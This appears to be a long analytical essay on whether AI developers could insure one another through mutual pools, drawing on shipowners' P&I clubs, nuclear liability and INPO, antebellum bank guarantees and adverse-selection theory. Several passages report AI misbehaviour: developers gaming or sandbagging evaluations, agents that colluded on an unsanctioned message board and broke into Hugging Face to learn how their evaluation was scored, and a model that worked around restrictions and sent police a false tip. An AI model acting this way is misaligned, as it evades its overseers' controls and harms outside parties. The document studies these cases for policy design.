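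### How shipowners' clubs charge their members

Shipowners use mutuals called Protection and Indemnity (P&I) clubs to insure their liability for such things as injured crew, damaged cargo and collisions. The first club dates from 1855. Twelve of them form the International Group, which insures over 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026).

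A shipowner's yearly premium, known as a call, depends partly on its record. For the 2026/27 policy year, West P&I warned members with adverse records that it would adjust their rates and terms where necessary. The call is an estimate, and a club can make a supplementary call if claims turn out worse than expected. A departing member can pay a release call, which West set at 15 percent, to avoid later demands.

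Supplementary calls once had no limit. According to *P&I Clubs Law and Practice*, they contributed to the end of several old clubs, whose members could not predict what they would owe and often could not cope when a very large claim arrived.

The clubs also insure one another. In 2026/27 the club whose member caused the loss pays the first $10 million, a retention that the UK P&I Club reports the group reviewed and left unchanged. All the clubs share the cost between $10 million and $100 million. Above that they have reinsurance, some of it from Hydra, the group's captive insurer. The top layer covers losses from $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion. A year earlier it began at $2.1 billion, according to the International Group of P&I Clubs.

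A still larger claim goes back to the clubs, and The Swedish Club says it may then have to charge its members an overspill call. A formula based on each ship's liability limit under an international convention caps what members can owe. *An eye on P&I*, a podcast by the insurance broker Marsh, put the theoretical maximum for one claim at $8.9 billion for 2025. Oil pollution has a separate limit of $1 billion.

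If a ship caused a $150 million collision, its club would pay the first $10 million, the twelve clubs would share the next $90 million, and reinsurance would cover the last $50 million. With an even split among the clubs, the ship's own club would pay $17.5 million, less than an eighth of the total. The owner would pay its deductible and a tiny share of the rest. The clubs therefore have to rely on prices and safety requirements, as the factory mutuals do.

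The clubs have good information for both. A fleet regularly produces small claims, and each club pays claims below $10 million itself, so a club that undercharges careless owners soon has a bad claims record. The larger claims that clubs share also recur. The group said that pool claims had returned to the higher levels of 2019 to 2021 after two quiet years (Wells, 2025, *IG P&I tweaks GXL structure for 2026/27 as pool claims activity shifts*).

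### A proposal to copy the clubs for AI

Afroze would set up similar pools for AI in finance, healthcare and human resources. The members would be companies that sell or use AI systems in a sector. Membership would be compulsory above a threshold, such as 10,000 employment decisions a year. Contributions would rise with the number of people a system affects and fall with safety practices such as bias audits and human oversight. Each pool would pay its own claims up to $50 million, the pools would share costs from $50 million to $500 million, and reinsurers would cover larger losses.

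Afroze suggests that the clubs avoid moral hazard because all members pay when one has a large loss, so all have a reason to prevent it. But this sharing creates the 1/N problem. Another part of the proposal deals with that problem better. The pool would compensate victims without requiring proof of fault, then recover the money from any member whose negligence or rule-breaking caused the harm. A negligent member that could afford to repay the pool would therefore keep most of its stake in preventing harm, provided the pool could prove what it had done.

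Under the contribution formula, a developer's payment rises with its volume and falls with evidence of care. This evidence would include written test procedures and plans for human oversight, which resemble the answers on a cyber insurer's questionnaire. But Afroze also wants the pools to employ technical staff and give lower rates for outside audits and continuous monitoring, so they could do better than cyber insurers have.

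These pools could also learn from experience, because they would have many members and a fair number of modest claims, such as the $2.3 million that SafeRent Solutions, a tenant-screening company, agreed to pay to settle a housing discrimination case. In this respect they would be more like the clubs than a mutual of five frontier developers would be. Afroze does not propose them for frontier developers.

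The comparison with shipping is weakest for correlated losses. One collision does not cause other ships to collide, but hospitals, banks and recruiters may all depend on the same AI model. Afroze's example of a catastrophic loss is a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which caused an estimated $10 billion of damage across several industries at once. After a similar failure in an AI model, all three pools would need help at the same time. Shipping's reinsurers already treat such risks separately. Skuld's *Renewal Update 2 policy year 2026/27* (2025) describes the group's main reinsurance as free and unlimited for every risk except malicious cyberattacks, Covid-19 and pandemics.

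### Measures that could set a developer's premium

An insurer can base a developer's premium only on what it can observe before a catastrophe. Weil suggests using training compute (the computing power used to train a model), evaluation results and how widely the model is deployed. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers of AI agents use evaluation scores as "quasi-actuarial" data in place of the loss records they lack.

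Evaluations put a model through set tasks to find out what it can do and how safely it behaves. They can be run on new models, which have no loss record yet. But a developer that knows the tests can train a model to pass them without making it safer in other situations. And if a high score on a test of dangerous abilities raises the premium, the developer has a reason not to try hard to bring out everything the model can do. A pool could make both tactics harder by keeping its tests secret and running them itself, but it would still have to guess how much a given score changes the chance of a catastrophe.

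Security audits examine more concrete things, such as whether a thief could copy a model or whether a model could get out of its test environment. A developer can tidy up before the auditors arrive, or steer them towards its best-protected systems. If the developer also picks and pays the auditor, Weil expects the auditor to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis, when they competed for business from the issuers they rated. A mutual would choose the auditor and pay for mistakes, although the companies under audit would own the mutual. Ownership by competitors does not rule out premiums based on audits, since American nuclear operators have accepted premiums that depend on inspection ratings.

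Charging for past incidents gives developers a reason to hide them. An owner whose tank has the insurer's highest basic rate would save at most $370 a year by concealing a leak, and would risk a penalty of $11,000 a day. In the AI example, the same 20 percent surcharge would add $100 million a year to a careful developer's $500 million premium. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people, according to Schwarcz and Wolff, so the pool would need stronger rules of its own. It could cancel the cover of a member that hid an incident, as tank insurers can, and add no surcharge for incidents that members reported promptly.

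Deployment scale is probably the hardest measure to falsify. Weil points out that insurers already charge employers for injury cover on an estimate of their payroll, then correct the bill at the end of the year, and a pool could do the same with computing power or use. A developer could still lower its measured scale by moving work to an affiliate outside the pool, or by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, so that others ran it on their own machines. Publishing the weights might also increase the danger. Weil would have the insurer reassess a developer after such a release or a major new training run. Even if scale were measured perfectly, charging by it would not reward a developer for taking more care.

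Weil would also have insurers charge more when a developer's risk is unclear. The surcharge would reward openness, even in a developer that was not especially safe, and would give the pool better information. It would not stop developers from gaming the risk measures. They will spend money on whatever lowers the premium most per dollar, including preparing for the tests if that is cheaper than making the model safer.

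### When the first large loss may be the only one

Insurers usually correct pricing mistakes through experience rating, which raises the premium of a customer that has had more losses than expected. This works for ships, but catastrophes are too rare. In the earlier example, a developer had a 1.25 percent yearly chance of causing the accident without a pool and a 4.2 percent chance under the equal split. A developer at the lower risk would have an 88 percent chance of going ten years without an accident, and one at the higher risk would have a 65 percent chance. If a pool first thought that a member was equally likely to be either, ten years without an accident would raise its confidence that the member was the safer kind only from 50 to 57 percent, and the member's models would have changed many times by then.

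The pool also cannot easily make up for this after an accident. With a 20 percent surcharge on a $500 million annual premium, it would need 480 years to collect the $48 billion that the other members pay under the equal split. The pool could set a much higher surcharge, but the developer might leave or go bankrupt first, and a large enough accident might bankrupt the pool as well.

Weil accepts that premiums are unlikely to reflect the most extreme risks, because an insurer that could never pay for such losses has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil responds that many precautions, including protection against theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of AI agents, guard against both ordinary and extreme losses. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Weil argues that the weakened safeguards and failed containment behind the breach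 would also contribute to the gravest scenarios.

A pool could therefore charge developers for near misses, which are more common than catastrophes. It would learn most from them where small and large accidents have the same causes, as small and large mill fires did. This is plausibly true of model theft and of systems that escape their tests. But a developer with no incidents of either kind could still sell a model that helps a customer make a biological weapon.

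## Whether rival developers can observe and discipline one another

Insurers have trouble charging a developer for its own risk because they cannot see how careful it is. Rival developers might see more, because they build similar systems, hire from the same small group of researchers, and can probably tell a serious safety test from a token one. In the example of the $60 billion accident, a pool whose members agreed on a level of care and enforced it did as well as one that charged accurate premiums. But members can enforce an agreement only if they find out what a rival is doing and are willing to act on it.

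### Mutual cover with and without observation

Arnott and Stiglitz's *Moral Hazard and Nonmarket Institutions* (1991) analyzes what happens when people who already have ordinary insurance also insure one another privately. Suppose, for example, that an insurer pays 80 percent of any fire damage to a man's house and leaves him the other 20 percent so that he has a reason to fix bad wiring. He and his brother then agree to pay half of each other's uninsured losses, so each bears only 10 percent of the damage from a fire in his own house. If neither can see whether the other fixes his wiring, both become less careful. Fires increase, and the insurer cuts its coverage to 60 percent. The man again bears 20 percent of his own loss, but his brother now bears another 20 percent. The brothers are no safer than before their agreement, and they carry a risk that a large insurer could bear more easily.

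If the brothers can inspect each other's wiring, the promise does no such harm. Each can help only if the other has made repairs, so both can have more protection without becoming careless. Arnott and Stiglitz conclude that mutual help is harmful when the helpers know no more than the insurer does, and beneficial when they can observe each other's effort perfectly.

Developers in a pool would know something about how careful the others are, but far from everything. They have little catastrophe insurance for a pool to displace, so if members could not observe one another's care, the pool would do harm mainly by making accidents more likely, which would hurt people outside it.

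In *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, Stiglitz (1990) applied the idea to the Grameen Bank of Bangladesh, which lent about $70 at a time to poor farmers. The farmers formed groups of about five and were responsible for one another's loans. No member could borrow again until the group had repaid its existing loans. About 2 percent of Grameen's loans went unpaid, compared with 60 to 70 percent at some other lenders. In Stiglitz's model, a borrower agrees to pay part of a neighbor's debt if the neighbor defaults, and in return gets a larger loan at a lower interest rate. Guaranteeing a neighbor's loan is risky, but the gain from safer borrowing outweighs the risk as long as the guarantee is small.

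The model assumes that neighbors learn about each other at no cost because they live close together, and that they cooperate. If both prefer a risky project, they choose it together and agree not to tell the bank. The guarantee works because it makes the safe project better for the pair. Members therefore use peer monitoring to enforce whatever they want as a group. Developers that jointly paid for all the damage would want few accidents, but if most of the damage fell on people outside the pool, they might well overlook one another's shortcuts.

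Later evidence suggests that the shared debt may have mattered less than Stiglitz thought. In 2014, the economists Xavier Giné and Dean Karlan reported no increase in default after a Philippine bank dropped joint liability for randomly chosen groups of borrowers. The groups kept meeting to make their payments, so borrowers may still have worried about how they looked to their neighbors.

### Free-riding on inspection

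Inspecting a rival costs money, and every other member benefits from the result. Suppose inspectors in the example could get developer A to raise its safety spending to the efficient $0.90 billion a year. The savings to its rivals would depend on how they share the loss.

| Arrangement | Each rival's payment if A causes the accident | Yearly saving to each rival | Yearly saving to all rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
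| Five members, equal split | $12bn | $400m | $1.6bn |
| Five members, $10bn retention | $10bn | $167m | $667m |
| Five developers, rivals pay only the excess over $40bn | $5bn | $21m | $83m |
| Fifty members, equal split | $1.2bn | $50m | $2.45bn |

If the inspections cost $200 million a year, a single rival would gain from paying for them only if five developers split losses equally, and even then it would prefer that someone else paid. With fifty members, nobody would pay alone, although together they would save twelve times the cost. Rivals have the most reason to watch A under the arrangement that most weakens A's own care. When they cover only losses above $40 billion, A is already fairly careful, and the inspections cost more than they save.

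A mutual can share the expense of inspection by hiring inspectors and charging every member for them. The unpleasantness of punishing a member is harder to share. Stiglitz noted that in a large group, each member would prefer that others make the effort to report an offender and incur the resulting ill will. A company that votes to penalize a competitor may also expect the competitor to vote against it next year.

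Armendariz de Aghion (1999), in *On the design of a credit agreement with peer monitoring*, modelled how group size affects these incentives. Some borrowers in the model could repay but pretend they cannot. Their peers can check on them, which takes effort, and shun the cheats. Adding a third borrower to a pair makes each one less inclined to check, because someone else is more likely to be able to cover the debt. But the new member also shares the work of checking, and a default becomes more expensive for whoever has to pay. She concluded that groups of intermediate size work best. Grameen had reached the same conclusion by trial and error, starting with groups of 20 and gradually reducing them to five.

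How members divide the monitoring also matters. If each borrower in a ring checks only the next one, two of them can more easily collude against a third. If everyone checks everyone else, cheating is harder to hide, but members duplicate work. Taking turns can be better if most of the effort goes into setting up an inspection. This is plausibly true of frontier AI, where an inspector needs rare expertise and secure access before starting.

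Repeated dealings could make developers' threats to punish one another credible. Che found in *Joint Liability and Peer Monitoring under Group Lending* that, under a plausible condition, free-riding makes joint liability unattractive for a single round of projects. If the projects repeat indefinitely, joint liability gives borrowers a credible way to punish one another, so group lending can be better than individual lending.

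In the AI example, similarly, a developer that alone raised its care to the efficient level under the equal split would lose about $400 million a year. If all five did so, each would gain about $1.2 billion a year. A developer that broke an agreement to do this would save $400 million a year until the others noticed and stopped cooperating, and would then lose $1.2 billion a year. Cheating would not pay if the others noticed within a few years. But they could not rely on accidents to detect it, since even the careless developer would have only a 4.2 percent chance of causing one each year. A developer that expected to win the race within a year or two might also care little about what its rivals did afterwards.

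### The layers of nuclear liability insurance

Nuclear power is the usual precedent for a pool of AI developers. The Price-Anderson Act, which dates from 1957 and was extended in 2024 to 2065, requires the operator of a large American reactor to buy as much liability insurance as the market offers. Since January 2024 that has been $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country owes a retrospective premium of up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, plus a 5 percent surcharge. An operator pays no more than about $25 million a reactor in any year. With roughly 95 reactors, the insurance and the premiums together come to about $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who paid for any damage beyond that.

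An accident that did $5 billion of damage to the public would use up the $500 million policy and leave $4.5 billion for the operators, or about $47 million a reactor. A company with one reactor would owe that amount whether or not its own reactor caused the accident. If it did, the company would bear about 1 percent of the damage to the public. The retrospective premium also does not vary with how safely a plant runs, so this layer has all the features that should weaken care.

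No operator has ever had to pay it. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania destroyed a reactor, but public claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, well within the first layer.

American Nuclear Insurers, a group of investor-owned insurance companies, sells the policies in that first layer. It sends specialized engineers to inspect the plants and gives the operators its reports and recommendations, according to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), which draws on Justin Gudgel's 2022 study of insurers as private regulators. An engineering rating factor raises or lowers each plant's premium based on the plant's performance. The group also keeps most of the premium in a reserve and, after ten years, returns what it has not needed for claims. It is the only seller of this cover, so operators cannot switch to a less strict insurer.

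The nuclear industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), pays for damage to its members' own plants, for cleaning them up, and for some of the cost of a long shutdown. After a bad year it can charge members up to ten times their annual premium. Trout and colleagues would model an AI mutual on NEIL, but NEIL, like the factory mutuals, does not insure harm to third parties.

### Peer review after Three Mile Island

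Nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, U.S. nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. NEIL, the utilities' mutual insurer, requires its members to belong to INPO. INPO's teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years. They watch the operators at work, examine maintenance and training, and give the plant a confidential grade. INPO also collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes and sends the lessons to every plant.

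INPO's grades matter partly because chief executives compare them at a yearly meeting, where an executive whose plant has done badly has to face the people who would suffer if it had an accident. Kandel and Lazear's *Peer Pressure and Partnerships* studies how shame, guilt and mutual monitoring can motivate people when a share of the profits would be too small to do so. INPO's members are in roughly that situation, since each operator bears only a small share of the financial cost of another's accident.

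*Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's history of INPO, describes how INPO dealt with Philadelphia Electric, which had for years ignored its warnings about the Peach Bottom plant. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took the exceptional step of sending its record of unheeded warnings to the company's board and to the NRC. The chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their jobs.

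Rival companies had removed the leaders of a large utility, which is more than any AI developer can do to another. But INPO had known about the problems for years and could not fix them, and it used its strongest sanction only after the government had closed the plant. INPO's confidentiality made it easier for operators to be frank, but also kept the board and the public from learning how serious the problems were.

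Safety improved greatly under this system. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000. Trout reports that commentators have found INPO very effective. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience, so the figures do not show how much of the improvement came from peer review.

### Shared liability and the other pressures on reactor owners

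In a short essay, aashishreddy argues that retrospective premiums gave each operator a stake in the others' safety, and that INPO emerged partly for this reason. The sums involved make that doubtful. When the utilities founded INPO in 1979, an operator could owe at most $5 million a reactor under Price-Anderson, and a charge that size for an accident that might never happen is a weak reason to let competitors' engineers into a control room. Congress raised the limit to $63 million only in 1988, when INPO had already been inspecting plants for years.

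The federal license was worth much more. Three Mile Island had a second, undamaged reactor, and its owner could not restart it until October 1985, more than six years after the accident. Any operator could see that the NRC might keep its reactors shut too, even because of an accident at another company's plant. INPO therefore protected the utilities from stricter regulation as well as from accidents. Operators took INPO's warnings seriously because they could expect the NRC to act eventually if they ignored them.

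Public trust tied the companies together even without a legal duty to pay. Trout, citing Rees and the legal scholar Neil Gunningham, attributes the success of self-regulation to peer pressure, the constant threat of regulation, and a shared liability "in the form of fragile public trust." This liability is a loss of reputation, which nobody can insure against through a pool. AI developers share a reputation only to some extent, because a disaster at one company could also send its customers to its competitors.

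Customers could not switch like this in 1979, because most utilities were local monopolies whose prices were set by state regulators. An operator in Illinois lost nothing by teaching one in Georgia how to prevent a pump failure, and it could usually recover the cost of safety improvements from its customers. Later deregulation provides a partial test of how much this mattered. In the late 1990s and 2000s, many American reactors passed to companies that sold power in competitive markets. The economist Catherine Hausman compared them with reactors that stayed under price regulation, and found in 2014 that safety had not deteriorated and had improved on some measures. So reactor owners can sell in a competitive market and still run safe plants. But electricity is a nearly uniform product, and reactor owners, unlike AI developers, do not race to release a better one. The companies Hausman studied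 were also already members of INPO and supervised by the NRC.

The US nuclear industry's record is good evidence that companies can inspect one another effectively, but weak evidence that sharing losses made them do so. NEIL, the industry's mutual insurer, did add pressure by insuring only members of INPO, the industry body that inspects plants. Operators must by law carry about $1 billion of property insurance, so an operator that lost NEIL's cover could risk losing its license.

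### Banks that guaranteed one another's debts

American banks before the Civil War shared losses under several sets of rules, and comparing them helps show what effects the rules had. The economist Charles Calomiris did this in *Is Deposit Insurance Necessary?* (1990). In Indiana, Ohio and Iowa, the banks that shared losses were legally branches of a state bank, but each had its own shareholders and kept its own profits, so they were in effect separate banks guaranteeing one another.

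| System | Members | What members owed for a failed bank | Who supervised them | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana, 1834–65 | 10 at first, later 20 | All its debts, without limit | A board on which every branch had a seat | None |
| Ohio, 1845–66 | About 40 at most | All its banknotes, without limit | A board that the branches controlled | A few |
| Iowa, 1858–65 | Up to 15 | All its banknotes, without limit | A board with members from the branches | None |
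| New York Safety Fund, 1829–66 | About 90 at its peak | 0.5% of their own capital a year, up to 3% | State bank commissioners | 11 in 1840–42 alone |

Indiana's board could examine any branch, limit its lending and dividends, and close it. Members used such powers because a reckless branch could ruin them. In the regional panic of 1854–55, more than half of the Indiana banks outside the system failed, but no member did. During the national panic of 1857, Ohio's board had sound branches lend to branches that were short of cash. It could do this safely because it already knew which branches were sound.

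In New York, by contrast, banks had little reason to monitor one another and no power to discipline a failing member. Each bank's contribution was small, did not depend on its risk, and stopped growing once it reached 3 percent of its capital, so another bank's failure cost it little. After the failures of the early 1840s, the fund could not pay what it owed, and the state had to borrow against the banks' future contributions. Calomiris attributes the difference between the states to the combination of mutual liability and the power to supervise. The guarantee funds that eight states set up after 1907, with many members and limited contributions, also collapsed.

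Three successes and one failure are too few to prove which rule mattered most. Indiana's system was smaller than New York's, but Ohio's succeeded with about 40 members, so size probably mattered less than the members' liabilities and powers. The branches mostly served different towns, and Indiana's had little local competition before the 1850s. Bankers could also learn a good deal about a branch from its ledger. If it had lent too much to one merchant, another banker could see that in an afternoon.

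Unlimited liability would also change the AI example less than one might expect, because in a five-member pool that pays the full $60 billion, each developer already stands to lose $12 billion and so has a reason to watch the others. New York's banks had no such reason. The developers still lack a board with the power to inspect a member and shut part of it down.

### Law firms that share secrets with competitors

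Big American law firms compete for clients and hire away one another's partners, but many of them insure one another against malpractice claims. Tom Baker and Rick Swedloff interviewed lawyers, insurers and brokers for *Mutually Assured Protection Among Large U.S. Law Firms* (2017). They found that nearly half of the 200 highest-earning firms belonged to mutuals, although commercial insurers would have covered them with fewer demands.

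The mutuals demand a lot of their members, who supply capital and partners' time and disclose their finances, governance, strategic plans and past claims. The mutuals examine where malpractice tends to begin, such as in how a firm accepts new clients, checks for conflicts of interest and supervises partners hired from elsewhere. A mutual can press a firm's managers to make changes, insure the firm on worse terms or ultimately expel it. Members also learn from one another's mistakes, because the mutual sees all their claims.

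This study is the best evidence that competition alone does not prevent mutual monitoring. It relies mainly on interviews and documents, so it cannot show how many claims the mutuals prevented. Firms with good controls may also be more willing to submit to inspection.

Law firms have less to hide from a mutual than AI developers do. A description of how a firm checks for conflicts of interest would not help a competitor win its clients, but some of what an AI inspector would want to see, such as how a company trains its models, could save a rival months of work. Malpractice claims are also frequent enough for a mutual to notice a pattern, and the methods of checking for conflicts change slowly. INPO can visit a reactor every two years because it changes little between visits, whereas a frontier developer may replace its main model several times in that time.

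### What a rival could have known in 2026

Two recent cases help show which failures a rival could have found. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have acted mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

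A competitor could have known almost none of this in advance. It might have guessed that OpenAI was testing large groups of agents on hacking tasks, but it could not have seen the message board. An inspector with access to OpenAI's systems would have had a better chance. The inspector could have tested whether the agents could reach one another or the internet, and would not have needed to predict what they would do. INPO's teams do similar work when they check whether a backup pump starts.

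The second case is less encouraging. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one version sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who later called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *Fortune*. Anthropic had all the relevant records and still found the problem late. A rival could not have known sooner without reading Anthropic's logs, which no company would allow.

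Peers could still have asked Anthropic and OpenAI whether they searched their logs for such behavior, how often they did so, and who had to be told about a discovery. Answers about a company's procedures stay useful for longer than the results of a test on one model. Such answers are also harder to fake during a visit than on a questionnaire. But a developer with good procedures can still produce an unsafe model, and inspectors may know no better than the developer which behavior to look for.

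METR's inquiry suggests that an independent body could get around the secrecy problem by examining a company's records and publishing findings about safety without giving the records to competitors. METR investigated after the damage was done, but a mutual could employ such a body permanently and give it the right to enter members' premises. The inspectors would need strict limits on what they told members, and perhaps a ban on joining a rival soon afterwards. They could inspect containment (the barriers that keep a model inside its test environment), security and incident reporting without learning much about how a company trains its models. They would need to see more to judge whether the company had trained a model merely to pass safety tests.

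### Antitrust limits on acting together

Some things a pool would do look like antitrust violations. If five companies exchange reports of break-ins, they probably reduce competition very little. If they agree to delay their next models, or charge one member so much that it cannot release its own, customers could argue that the companies have restricted supply. Reactor owners had less reason to worry about this, because most of them did not sell to the same customers.

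OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver (*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, Claims Journal, 2026). He compared the work to safety cooperation among airlines. The comparison is fair for exchanging information, but airlines do not usually decide together when a competitor may fly a new aircraft.

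Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Lawmakers had added the bill to the annual defense bill by mid-September, but any AI proposal had little chance of passing before the end of the year. As described, the exemption would protect companies that exchange warnings, but it would not obviously protect a pool that penalized a member for releasing a model too early, which is the power a pool would need most.

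### How far the developers' joint body has gone

The companies have begun to plan an organization that could do some of INPO's work. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it.

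In July the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet AI models with industry help, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026). Some AI companies resisted the plan. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly advised the president against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). A draft executive order then failed to win enough support within the administration.

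Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to continue without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch a body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the body would decide how companies should test a model before release, what they must report when something goes wrong and who qualifies as an outside auditor, but nobody has said how it would enforce its rules.

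Li Jia reported for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that the working group was also still debating whether the body should test models itself or leave testing to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does some but may lack the resources to do enough. The founders had not settled the membership rules either. The body was not expected to assess Meta or many developers of open models in its first round, though it might do so later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the standards would keep competitors out.

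VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that by 20 October six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, were working on different versions of voluntary self-regulation. The only compulsory part was the incident reporting that the White House had demanded earlier that month. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in early December companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on responsible development drafted by a British nonprofit. Such a list can help companies agree on what to inspect, but it doesn't give them the right to inspect one another.

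None of these plans would make the developers pay for one another's accidents, so they would not cause moral hazard. They would also give a company less reason than a pool would to report a careless competitor. A pool and a standards body could support each other, as NEIL and INPO do, if the pool covered only developers that met the body's standards and accepted its inspections. But a reactor owner that lost its insurance could lose its license, whereas an AI developer that left the pool or was expelled could keep releasing models.

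## Which developers would join a pool and which would leave

A developer that can keep releasing models without insurance will join a pool only if it thinks membership is worth the price. That judgment will differ between careful and reckless developers, and between a company with $5 billion and one with $100 billion. Because a pool cannot inspect companies that never join, its effect on safety depends partly on who its members are.

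### Safe and risky customers who look alike

The standard theory of adverse selection comes from a 1976 article by Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz. *Participating insurance contracts and the Rothschild-Stiglitz equilibrium puzzle* (Picard 2009) explains their model and proposes a solution to a problem it left open. In the model, each customer knows how likely he is to have an accident, but insurers can't tell safe customers from risky ones. Insurers therefore offer one policy that covers the whole loss at a high price per dollar of cover, and another that covers part of the loss at a low price. Risky customers choose full cover because they are more likely to need it, while safe customers choose partial cover because they are less likely to have to pay the rest.

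The partial policy must be small enough that risky customers don't want it. Suppose, unrealistically, that homeowners have a 10 percent yearly chance of a fire if they are safe and 20 percent if they are risky. Each owns $100,000, including a house worth $75,000, and their satisfaction grows with the square root of their wealth, a common way to model dislike of risk. Risky owners insure the whole house for $15,000. Safe owners can buy only about $18,800 of cover at the fair rate for their risk, because risky owners would also buy any larger policy at that rate.

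If risky owners are rare, say a tenth of the market, an insurer can sell all owners a common policy with $57,000 of cover for $6,270, and both groups prefer it to the separate policies. But a competitor can then offer $45,000 of cover for $4,800. Safe owners switch to it, while risky owners stay with the first insurer because they want the extra cover. The competitor makes an average of $300 per customer, while the first insurer loses money because its remaining customers pay $6,270 each and cost it $11,400 on average. The market therefore has no equilibrium, because the common policy can displace the separate ones but can't last itself.

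### What surplus sharing changes

Picard argues this problem disappears if policyholders share the insurer's surpluses and deficits. If a competitor took the safe owners from a mutual selling the common policy, the mutual would have to charge each remaining member another $5,130. Risky owners would expect this and move to the competitor too, which would then lose $150 per customer. The competitor therefore has no reason to make the offer, and the members never have to pay the extra charge. Picard predicts that mutuals will be common where safe customers subsidize risky ones. The safe customers are willing to pay the subsidy because it gets them more cover than they could buy separately.

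Smith and Stutzer (1990), in *Adverse Selection, Aggregate Uncertainty, and the Role for Mutual Insurance Contracts*, predict a different pattern. In their model, a bad year can affect the whole insurance market. Safe customers buy policies that share this risk, and risky customers pay a fixed premium to an investor-owned insurer. Agreeing to share the risk probably signals that a customer is safe in the same way as accepting partial cover. A safe customer is less likely to have an uncovered loss in the same year as a supplementary call, so sharing the risk is less of a burden for him than for a risky customer.

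In this second model, a mutual attracts careful members. Wu (2005) points out in *A theoretical note on the mutual insurance cooperatives* that some mutuals began in trades that considered themselves low-risk and wanted to avoid the mix of customers that other insurers attract. The New England mill owners fit this description. In a related model by Ligon and Thistle, which Barigozzi and colleagues summarize, safe customers form small mutuals and risky ones form large mutuals. A small pool spreads losses less well, which deters risky customers more than safe ones.

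Picard's solution is less likely to work for AI developers because it depends on risky customers being able to follow safe ones to a new insurer. Three careful developers could leave a pool of five, start their own and refuse to admit the other two. All these models also assume that customers dislike risk enough to pay for protection, whereas Trout treats firms as typically indifferent to risk.

### Five developers with unequal risks

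Suppose the five developers in the earlier example of a $60 billion accident do not have that dislike of risk. Suppose also that three of them each have a 1 percent yearly chance of causing the accident, and the other two each have a 3 percent chance. Each can still pay $40 billion. To isolate the decision to join, assume that membership does not change how careful anyone is and that the pool costs nothing to run.

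| | Safe developer | Risky developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an accident | 1% | 3% |
| Expected yearly loss outside the pool | $0.4bn | $1.2bn |
| Flat premium, if all five join | $1.08bn | $1.08bn |
| Premium based on the developer's own risk | $0.6bn | $1.8bn |

At the flat premium, the safe developers leave because they would pay $680 million a year more than they expect to lose outside the pool. The pool then has to charge the two risky developers $1.8 billion each. They expect to lose only $1.2 billion each outside the pool, so they leave too, and the pool has no members.

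Surplus sharing doesn't prevent this. Suppose the members paid nothing in advance and split the cost of each accident five ways. Together they would cause an average of 0.09 accidents a year, and each accident would cost every member $12 billion. Each member would again pay an average of $1.08 billion a year.

Risk-based premiums would not bring the safe developers in either. A safe developer would pay $0.6 billion to avoid an expected loss of $0.4 billion, because a third of the cover is for damages it would otherwise avoid paying by going bankrupt. A risky developer's premium would exceed its expected loss by $0.6 billion, compared with $0.2 billion for a safe one. Replacing a flat premium with risk-based ones would therefore shift the strongest reason to stay out from the safe developers to the risky ones.

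The pool could avoid charging for those extra damages by covering only $40 billion, which is what each developer can pay. A flat premium would then be $0.72 billion, and the safe developers would still leave. But if the pool also charged each developer for its own risk, membership would cost exactly what the developer expected to lose outside the pool, so even a slightly risk-averse developer would join. Victims, however, would still be $20 billion short after an accident.

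### Voluntary deposit insurance in Kansas

Kansas opened a deposit insurance fund in 1909 and let state-chartered banks decide whether to join. Wheelock and Wilson (1994), in *Can Deposit Insurance Increase the Risk of Bank Failure?*, explain that the state made membership voluntary because of complaints that conservative banks would have to protect the depositors of banks more likely to fail. To join, a bank normally had to have operated for a year and passed a state examination. It also needed capital equal to at least 10 percent of its deposits, until the state dropped that rule in 1917.

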